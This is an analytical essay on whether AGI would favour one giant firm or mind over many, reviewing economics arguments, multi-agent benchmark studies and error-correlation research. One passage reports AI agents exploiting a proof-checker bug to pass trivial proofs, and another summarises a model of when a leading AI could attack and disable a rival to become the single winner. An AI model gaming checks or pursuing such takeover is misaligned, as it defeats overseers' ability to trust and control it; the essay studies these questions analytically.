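Coordination costs in human companies grow faster than the number of people. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can, would remove most of this extra growth. Dai attributes much of it to people wanting different things. Managers build up their own departments, for instance, and the company pays for audits to catch them. Dai thinks almost all the costs of these conflicting goals would disappear if the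 workers were copies of one AGI, or AGIs that all tried to do what the chief executive wanted. The AGIs wouldn't need explicit utility functions, which the goal merging he had proposed earlier seemed to require.

One of these costs arises because customers hide how much they would pay. Suppose one company is the only maker of a certain steel, which costs it $20 a tonne to make. One customer would pay up to $100 for a tonne, and another would pay up to $50. The maker earns $80 if it charges $100 and sells one tonne, but only $60 if it charges $50 and sells two. So it charges $100, and the second customer goes without steel that was worth $30 more to them than it cost to make. The maker could avoid this by charging each customer what the steel is worth to them, but the customers have no reason to tell it the truth. If all three were copies of one AI with one goal, the maker could ask the customers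 what the steel was worth to them, and they would have no reason to lie.

Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, and added that a system with loyal parts could more easily keep its plans secret, since it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire away or bribe.

This works only if the copies care about the same outcomes, and developers can't yet guarantee that. Genewein and colleagues describe a recent study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, but some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Because the agents disagreed about cheating, a firm staffed by them would still have needed auditors.

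AI workers who agreed perfectly with one another might still disagree with the firm's owners. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this conflict to get worse (*What fully automated firms will look like*, 2025), because the AIs running the company would know everything about it, while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now.

Larger organisations also lose more information in reporting. Suppose a company has 100,000 front-line workers and each manager can follow ten people. It needs 10,000 managers above the workers, 1,000 above those, then 100, then ten, and then a chief executive. News from a worker passes through five conversations to reach the top. If each conversation keeps 80% of what matters, about a third of it reaches the chief executive. If each manager could follow 1,000 people, the news would pass through only two conversations, and 64% would arrive.

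High bandwidth permits more centralised control, as Genewein and colleagues argue with the example of an AI chief executive that can talk to every employee. Patel goes further and imagines a central AI called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, which sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. The copies could pass on written summaries, exchange the numbers that networks use internally, or edit the central AI's weights directly. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again."

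That claim is too strong. The experiments on merging networks described earlier gave worse results as they combined more models, so absorbing the experience of a million specialists may be hard. Genewein and colleagues also note that in large AI systems, moving data between chips can take longer than the computing.

Narrow channels may even be useful. In a footnote, Patel suggests that AIs might do better to keep exchanging short messages, because having to compress information produces insight. Genewein and colleagues report a related argument by Neil Lawrence, who thinks people form deep models of the world partly because so little information can get in and out of their heads. Machines with wide channels may not need such models and so may never learn to form them. If he is right, a chief executive who received all the available information could understand it less well.

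AI would probably change the third limit, managers' attention, the most. Pichai can't personally oversee Google's roughly 200,000 employees, but Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers and reviewing every product. A firm could then buy as much managerial attention as it could afford, and Patel suggests that spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone might be worthwhile.

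Whether this lets the firm grow without limit depends on whether the AI can oversee each job separately. If each job needs the same amount of oversight however large the firm is, managing an extra job stops getting harder. But if the AI also has to consider how each job affects every other, the work grows much faster than the firm, because 10 jobs make 45 pairs and 1,000 jobs make 499,500. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single AI system. If every small part had to compete for resources in an internal market, measuring demand and performance would take more computing than the resulting information was worth.

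A firm can avoid most of this by ignoring most of the pairs. Dai uses a model from Hanson in which each division works like a separate company, and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. The firm would still gain something by growing, because its divisions could charge one another what goods cost to make.

Dai was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had said that his main difficulty in large companies was understanding their large and complicated plans, rather than having different aims from theirs. Shah later said he had become more convinced that conflicts of interest do more harm than other problems. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly, and Dai couldn't find out what other causes Hanson had in mind.

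### The case for one firm

Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything if the only aim were to maximise output. He thought some countries might foresee this and put all their productive resources under one AGI to out-compete countries that did not.

The cost of training also pushes firms to grow. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $1 million per copy for 1,000 copies, but only $1,000 per copy for a million. Patel points out that a firm with many copies could afford to give them far deeper training than any person gets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents keep improving as they collect data, and that a firm can pass each improvement on to all its other agents. If skills learned in one industry carry over to another, the firm has a reason to expand into both. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) goes further, arguing that economists have wrongly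 assumed that production will always need coordination between separate agents, and that once a single computing system does the coordinating, there is no longer a choice between firm and market.

A developer can spread the cost of training by hiring out copies of its model to thousands of other companies, as AI developers do now, without running the whole economy itself. Access to the data those copies collect is a better reason to expand, since customers may not want to share it.

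AI would also make markets cheaper to use. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists searching for suppliers, writing contracts, monitoring them and settling payments among the tasks that software could take over. Coase gave the costs of the first two as reasons for firms to exist. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) agrees that lower costs are a good reason to move work outside the firm, but notes that they do not settle who answers for the result. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites earlier research on human companies, which found that information technology led to decentralisation and that cheaper communication made organisations flatter. A flatter company can still be very large, so this is only weak evidence that firms would shrink.

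In the furniture maker's terms, AI would reduce both *m* and *c*. Dai's argument gives a reason to expect *c* to fall further than *m*, because two AIs with different goals would still have something to hide from each other, however cheaply they could write a contract. Nobody has measured how much further it would fall.

### What one firm would lose

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that markets coordinate knowledge scattered among many people. A shopkeeper who notices that customers have started asking for thicker gloves can order more without explaining why. AI weakens this objection considerably, since a central system could receive every shop's records and conversations as they happened. It would still react slowly wherever local conditions changed faster than information could reach it.

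The loss of outside prices is harder to make up for. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped develop linear optimisation, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. This method would allocate resources perfectly under the same idealised conditions in which a market would. Soviet planners could not run an economy that way because it required solving for millions or billions of variables. Companies now routinely solve problems with millions, so lack of computing power is a weaker objection to planning than it was.

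However, the planner still needs to know what things are worth. Suppose it has 100 tonnes of steel. It values a tractor, which takes two tonnes, at 10 and a refrigerator, which takes one tonne, at 4. Tractors yield 5 a tonne and refrigerators only 4, so the planner makes 50 tractors and treats steel as worth 5 a tonne in all its other decisions. If a tractor is worth only 6, it yields 3 a tonne, and the steel should have gone into refrigerators. With competing firms, refrigerator makers who saw this could have outbid the tractor makers. A firm that owned both factories could still learn from what the public paid for refrigerators, but it would have no rival bidding for the steel and showing that its valuation was wrong.

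Branwen thinks successful systems often combine a fast method that may be mistaken with a slow one tied to real results. In business, the fast method is planning inside a company, and the slow one is profit and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is a very poor signal for any single company, because it is one yes-or-no result after billions of decisions and doesn't show which of them was wrong. It works only across many companies, where good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors. Patel relies on this argument when he says that one "gigafirm" is not inevitable, since a company that grows too large risks making plans that no longer match the market. He gives only 25% odds that his essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

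Shah raised the same problem with Hanson's divisions. Once they belong to one firm, they no longer compete with outsiders and all survive or fail together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the firm could close those that lost money. Shah granted this, but he had been assuming that each division would become the only supplier in its field, leaving the firm with nothing to replace it. A sensible owner could run two steelworks on different methods and compare them, but it would have to choose to keep paying for the duplication, since no rival would force it to. Nobody could test the owner itself by the same kind of comparison.

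Competition between AI firms might work better than competition between human ones. Branwen notes that human companies vary and the market selects among them, but they can't reproduce, because a new division staffed by different people may be nothing like its parent. Patel argues that AI firms could copy themselves exactly, which would make them evolve much faster. This is a reason to keep several firms, though they might all end up using copies of the same design.

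### Owners, agents and minds

A large owner controls many assets, which need not work together. For example, an investment fund can own shares in two competing airlines. A large agent pursues one goal through all its parts, as Dai's copies of one AGI would. A large mind has a single stream of thought.

Training costs favour a large owner, or at least a large developer with many customers. The saving from removing conflicts of interest favours a large agent. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating copies as one AGI, and compares the group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. It took millions of people sharing what they learned to take over the world, because no single human was clever enough to do it. Neither the argument from training costs nor the one from conflicts of interest requires copies to share a train of thought, and Hanson's divisions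 save effort by leaving one another alone.

Economies of scale would favour a large mind only if it did more useful thinking than many smaller minds using the same total computing power. Genewein and colleagues list this as an open question, including for the extreme case of a single monolithic system. Developers have made models much more capable by making them larger, which favours big minds, but the returns eventually diminish. Today's models also plateau fairly quickly when given more computing power to think about one problem. A developer could then add more copies, but these help only with problems that a group can divide up. A group of near-identical models may also miss the benefit that human groups get from having different specialists.

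Genewein and colleagues don't predict whether Borg-like collectives of similar agents or something more like a market will prevail. In a market, agents would coordinate through auctions and prices, and the whole system might solve problems that none of its members understood. A group of AGIs could also act as one large agent without being one large mind. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation, for example, could be a group agent with beliefs and goals that differ from those of its member AGIs.

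### Whether the leader could stop the rest

Economies of scale alone don't produce a single winner, because several countries could grow at the same time. Dai expected countries that resisted centralisation to fall behind in wealth and bargaining power until they hardly mattered. He compared this to the period when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West and many Westerners wanted to copy it. He admitted that the example is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah replied that a less efficient country doesn't vanish, that laws already prevent many mergers, and that voters may want to keep power divided. If enough countries resist centralisation, or enough centralise at the same time, the world would have several very large agents.

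In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first powerful AI could disable the second before the second could defend itself. Both AIs go through a takeoff, which ends when an AI is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The second starts its takeoff later by a lag time *L*. An attack takes a time *A* to plan and carry out, and a defence takes a time *D*. If both takeoffs last for a time *T*, the first AI can attack at *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from *L* + *T* + *D*. The first wins if it gets there sooner. *T* appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition for a single winner is

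*A* < *L* + *D*

If all AIs take the same time to become powerful, how long they take makes no difference. The second AI has to make up for its late start as well as prepare its defence, so it can lose even if defending takes half as long as attacking.

If *A* = 100, *D* = 50 and *L* = 51, in any unit of time, the defence is ready at 101, just after the attack, so the first AI wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then suppose that both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer. The attack now comes at 150 and the defence is ready at 75 + 51 = 126, so both AIs survive. If much larger resources instead halved the original attack and defence times, the attack would come at 50 and the defence would be ready at 76, so the first AI would win easily. Growth in everyone's resources therefore helps the leader in this model, because it shortens the attack and defence times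 but not the lag.

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would really take, but rough estimates are enough to give a probability of a single winner. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the first AI must win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence about twice as quick as an attack could reasonably put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. If the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and each varies by only a few units, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

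They lean towards expecting a single winner. In computer security, an attacker can get in by finding one weakness that the defender missed, which favours attack when both sides spend little. With more spending, a defender can find and fix nearly all the weaknesses, so the advantage may switch to defence. More AI projects would probably shorten the lag, because there would be fewer gaps between one project's abilities and the next.

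Even an AI that could win might not attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, sharing the world at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If trade with the other AI made sharing worth 95, it would need to be more than 95% sure of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks costly and giving AIs different abilities, so that they have more to gain from trade.

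The simple model has two AIs and one round of action, and it rules out any bargain between them. With ten AIs of similar strength, an attack on one might lead the other nine to retaliate, and the leader would have to disable all of them before any had a defence. Even with two, the leader has a reason to settle if war would destroy much of what it hoped to win. Such a settlement could leave two large agents in place even if the leader could have destroyed the other.

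## Whether groups of AI agents outperform single ones

Researchers can already test, on a small scale, whether one mind thinks better than many on the same computing budget. They give a problem either to one AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps, or to several agents that can talk to one another. Evans and colleagues base part of their case for plurality on related experiments on arguments between points of view inside a single model.

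A comparison of one agent with several is easy to get wrong. Five agents that talk for two rounds call the model ten times, while a single agent that answers straight away calls it once. If the group does better, the reason may be the discussion or just the extra computing.

### Groups on an equal budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much of the groups' advantage remains under a fairer comparison. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, covered 14 pairings of a model with a test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among the five copies' first answers, given before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Debate made the group less accurate here, and it took more computation than the vote because it began with those same five answers and then added to them.

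Across the nine studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that could make several attempts or had a similar budget. Groups did worse in eight studies and better in one. Groups beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the gain disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts.

A vote among five is still too easy a rival, because debating agents also have to read one another's messages, and models use computing power on every token (a word or piece of a word) that they read or write. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

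*KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes and does not just read. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair test would therefore set the five debaters against a vote among 20. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a test with equal tokens, using one openly available model and a set of hard multiple-choice questions, debate scored 1.5 points below voting.

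A vote among separate copies is also a group, though its members never talk, so this is not quite a win for one mind over many. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared groups that talk and groups that only vote with one unbroken train of thought. They gave every system the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions required combining several facts, for example to find where the director of a certain film went to school.

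With 500 thinking tokens in total, a single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly, averaged over the models and two sets of questions. Two agents that debated got 38.0%, and a chain of agents that each did one step got 37.6%. Independent workers whose answers went to a judge got 31.0%, presumably because each had too few tokens to finish its reasoning. Independent attempts helped in Choi's study, where they added computing, but hurt here, where they split a fixed amount of it.

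The single agent was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest. At 100 tokens, debate beat the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this because no system could reason usefully with so few. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better in groups on one set of questions at 500 tokens, by 66% to 60%. However, a single Gemini agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the limit, while several calls to the model produced more of it, so the groups may have used more computing.

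The question is still open. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) takes the opposite side, as its title announces.

### What agents gain and lose by talking

Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect one agent to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents in a group pass on. Because the agents write *M* from *C*, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

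I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Jiang and colleagues applied to their linked brains. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that made perfect use of everything in front of it would therefore never do worse than a group working from summaries.

But current models use the information they are given imperfectly. They overlook facts in the middle of long documents and get distracted by irrelevant material, so a group that splits up the reading could find more of the relevant information than a single agent would. The theorem covers only the ideal case, so it doesn't show how long or messy a task has to be before a group does better.

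Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows that discussion can add information only when agents hold different evidence. If they all have the same evidence, discussion is only one way to use more computing. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Two agents who share what they saw can still only guess, but all three together can work out the answer.

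Agents that hold different pieces of evidence may still fail to combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents that each saw only part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. The debating agents beat a vote that had a smaller budget, but they did worse than random guessing and worse than a control group of agents that received messages unrelated to the question.

Debate can also lead agents away from the truth. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer gives it up with probability *b*. The share of agents who are right then moves towards

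*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that in each round of discussion, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The share of agents with the right answer then moves toward 75%. A group that starts with 60% right improves to 66% after one round, while a group that starts with 90% right falls to 84%. This model uses fixed switching rates, though real agents are probably more likely to switch when more of their peers disagree with them. Still, it shows how the same discussion could help weak agents and harm strong ones.

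### Parallel and sequential tasks

The largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of longer tasks that need tools, in 260 combinations. It compared a single agent with four types of group. In one, the agents worked alone and a program pasted their results together. In the others, an orchestrator gave out the work and checked it, the agents debated as equals, or the group did both. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst types of group.

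| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks, groups scored an average of 0.3% lower than single agents, but the results differed greatly from task to task. In the financial work, one agent read the news and regulations, another read company filings, a third studied operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. In *Minecraft*, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A group given the same job had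 one agent look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another check supplies that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

Kim, Gu and colleagues gave these two tasks nearly the same score for complexity, so difficulty does not explain the gap. The important difference is whether the steps depend on one another. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) distinguish between trying several complete solutions in parallel and splitting one solution into parts that are worked on in parallel. Combining the two methods helped most on moderately difficult tasks, and adding more of either did not always help.

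Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. When they checked the rule on the software and command-line jobs, it held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a task. The evidence is weaker than this result suggests, because debating agents still gained a little on office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and the evidence for the effect in their statistical model was only suggestive under stricter tests.

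It is also unclear whether the groups and the single agent used equal amounts of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues say that they matched the total number of steps and reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt, but they also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Those multiples exactly match the ratios of the number of turns the systems took, so they may measure turns rather than tokens. If the groups did use more computing, their losses in *Minecraft* are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gains in finance may have come from the extra computing.

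### Errors and the cost of more agents

The same study reports that groups amplified errors 17.2 times when their agents worked independently and 4.4 times when they worked under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the record of tokens used, the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Those with independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the single agent.

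Those agents also couldn't correct one another, because nobody compared their answers or took a vote, so they are a poor guide to what independent judgement can do. An orchestrator caught some kinds of mistake. Agents working under one forgot something they had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. When agents both took orders from an orchestrator and talked among themselves, misunderstandings between them introduced a new kind of error, at a rate of 12.4%.

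The cost of talking grows faster than the group. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the number of agents, *n*, as

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so ten agents that each did the full job without talking would take 72. The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, though this is a projection from averages for much smaller groups. In the paper's test of group size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated.

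*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in app development. Tokens used per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept rising throughout. Companies still run much larger groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Kimi, an AI system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can split a task among up to 300 sub-agents, and that Anthropic attributes most of the gain from its multi-agent research system to the extra tokens. *Avalon-M1* also describes a project in which 16 agents worked in parallel until they all ran into the same large bug, after which more agents would not have helped.

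Stapledon thought that a joined mind needs members who differ, and Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a small test of this idea with 13 teams of mixed models. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strongest model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their best member. But these teams mixed strong models with weak ones, and a fairer test would use equally good models that know different things.

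### Arguments inside one model

Some models may simulate a debate on their own. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, examined whether that working resembles a conversation.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four features of the written reasoning: questions that the text asks and then answers, shifts of viewpoint, clashes between viewpoints, and reconciliations. Such questions were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base, after allowing for length. Shifts of viewpoint were 21.3 points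 more common. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini identified seven voices in its reasoning, one of which kept objecting to words that weren't in the original.

Kim, Lai and colleagues checked the judge on 1,196 debates between people, with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but it would presumably also find several voices in a play by one author, so finding several voices doesn't show that there are several speakers.

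Kim, Lai and colleagues next tested whether the conversational style causes better answers, using a smaller model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and found one that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then gave the model 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they amplified the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

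Changing one feature doubled the accuracy, but the explanation is uncertain. The change also led the model to check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, and checking is a large part of this game. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that habits such as checking account for only about a fifth of the effect, but that estimate depends on their statistical model being right about what causes what. They adjusted for length when counting conversational behaviour but not when comparing accuracy, so the accuracy figures don't show what happens when computing is equal.

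In another experiment, two small models trained on the same puzzles after first seeing either dialogues or monologues that reached the same correct answers. After 40 steps of training, the first model had 38% accuracy if it had seen dialogues and 28% if it had seen monologues. After 150 steps, the second had 40% and 18%. A version of the first model that had seen neither eventually caught up, and it developed the conversational style without being rewarded for it.

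Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. For this question, one mind is the better description. Each voice uses the same weights, has access to everything the others write and ends when the text ends, so none could hold private information or develop a view independently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise classes a single long chain of reasoning as one agent.

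If so, these experiments support only part of what Evans and colleagues conclude from them. They are good evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it has to be between separate minds. They may also help explain why debating groups do poorly on an equal budget, since a single reasoning model already generates opposing arguments without spending any of its budget on messages between agents.

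### Two million agents and no instructions

All the groups described so far had an organiser who told the agents to work together. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than two million members and nobody in charge of the discussion. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 questions there from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, using accounts that looked like any other agent's.

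At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions. When a judge read each discussion as a whole, the figure was 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The main reason for the gap is that 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions as a whole reached the right answer for three. GPT-5.2 answered five of the same questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven, so the discussions trailed by only two to four questions. Most comments were praise or chatter, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that gave answers away and showed the rest to nine models as background. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one stayed the same.

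The researchers then made the tasks easier. They posted 103 school arithmetic problems and split the necessary facts across comments from different agents. Agents replied to only ten of the problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were right. In the easiest test, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such threads, 35 got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments in the others continued the count correctly.

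Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone. The arithmetic test supports this conclusion, since the agents that replied could combine the facts. But the study doesn't address whether many minds think better than one on the same computing power, because almost none of the two million agents spent any computing on the questions. In another evaluation, though, many agents coordinated without anyone asking them to, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

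### From present systems to far more capable ones

The mathematical results would hold for minds of any ability. A superintelligence could not get more information from a summary than the original contained, and a thousand copies with the same evidence could only use discussion to work out more of what that evidence implies. So the case for many communicating minds will always be strongest where they know different things.

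The measured results are much less likely to carry over. The 45% rule, even if it is sound, depends on both the task and the model. A more capable system would score above 45% on all six tasks in the table, but people would then give it harder work, and it might again fail more often than not. So the rule doesn't show that groups become pointless as models improve.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also tested only small groups, of up to nine agents. Genewein and colleagues list very large groups of AIs as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside bigger models, new kinds of AI and systems that improve themselves. They calculate that if the past decade's trends in hardware, spending and efficiency lasted another ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they run now. We can't learn from an experiment with nine agents how billions would organise themselves.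 Kim, Gu and colleagues accept that larger groups might begin to specialise or form hierarchies on their own, though communication overhead might also prevent this.

In most of the groups, developers had also trained the models individually and then told them to cooperate. *Avalon-M1* is an attempt to train agents on collective rewards instead, and teams that learn together may waste less effort. Kim, Gu and colleagues mention that agents might also reduce overhead by sharing their internal activity directly instead of writing messages in words. That would help groups, but it would also make them more like the linked minds that Sotala and Valpola describe.

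Finally, most of the tests used tasks small enough for one agent to keep in view, which favors single agents. On a project that lasts for years, a single agent would have to leave notes for itself and would lose information in them, as a group does in its messages. A group can also have members where data is collected. A mind near Neptune could start analyzing a reading hours before it reached Earth.

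## Whether one mind or many would survive better

Even if one mind did more thinking than a group with the same computing power, the group might last longer. Physical destruction, a mistake that reaches every part, or a war could end either. These threats call for different precautions, and some precautions against one threat make another worse.

### Physical damage

Suppose that each data centre has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a disaster in any century, and that these risks are independent. A mind that runs in one data centre then has a 1% chance of dying each century. If it is spread over ten and needs them all, the chance rises to about 9.6%. If it instead keeps a complete copy in each of four, it dies only if all four are destroyed, and the chance falls to one in a hundred million.

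It could get most of this protection without storing everything four times. Engineers already split files using codes that can rebuild the original from any seven of ten pieces. Together the pieces take up only about 1.4 times as much space as the file. If each is kept at a different site, the chance of losing four or more, and with them the file, is about two in a million.

Spreading out to survive disasters doesn't require separate minds. The sites must be placed so that no single disaster destroys them all, and a thousand independent minds in one city could all die in the same earthquake. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on war between civilisations in different star systems, notes that self-contained habitats far out in a system might escape a first attack. These habitats would be just as hard to hit if they all held copies of one mind.

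Dispersing a single mind makes its parts wait longer for one another. A backup ten light-years away is at least ten years out of date, so a mind restarted from it would have forgotten its last ten years. Restarting it also requires someone to notice the loss and have the hardware to run the copy.

Backups give little protection against damage that is copied along with the data. If a mind updates its copies every hour, a corrupted goal will reach all of them within the hour. An older copy might still be sound, but a mind whose goals have changed has no reason to go back to it. Nearly identical copies can also fail together, even when they are far apart. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew potatoes all over the island, but many grew one variety, the Lumper, from pieces of earlier tubers, so the plants were nearly identical. Blight ruined the crop across most of the country.

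### Shared error

Separate minds protect against mistakes only if some of them are right when others are wrong. Statisticians describe this with the correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. If every pair among *n* judges has the same correlation, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

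independent judges. The formula comes from averaging. If one judge's errors have variance *v*, the average of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each judge also shares part of its error with the *n* − 1 others.

With *r* = 0.3, 100 judges count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent judges. A million would count as hardly any more, because the formula levels off at 1/*r*. In a perfectly fused mind *r* is 1, so the mind counts as one judge however many brains it contains.

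Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine language models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges. The correlation between their errors, *r*, was 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. No number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

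Other papers report similar results for different tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to the forecasters' correlation.

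| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judges checking product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

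Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on a wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found more similar mistakes in more capable models. The three frontier models in the table, each from a different company, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

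Some of this correlation could be an artefact of difficulty, since models may all fail on hard questions without sharing a blind spot. When Hossain and colleagues controlled for difficulty, the correlation among frontier models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell slightly on another. But they measured difficulty by how well small models did, so their adjustment would miss questions that are hard only for large models.

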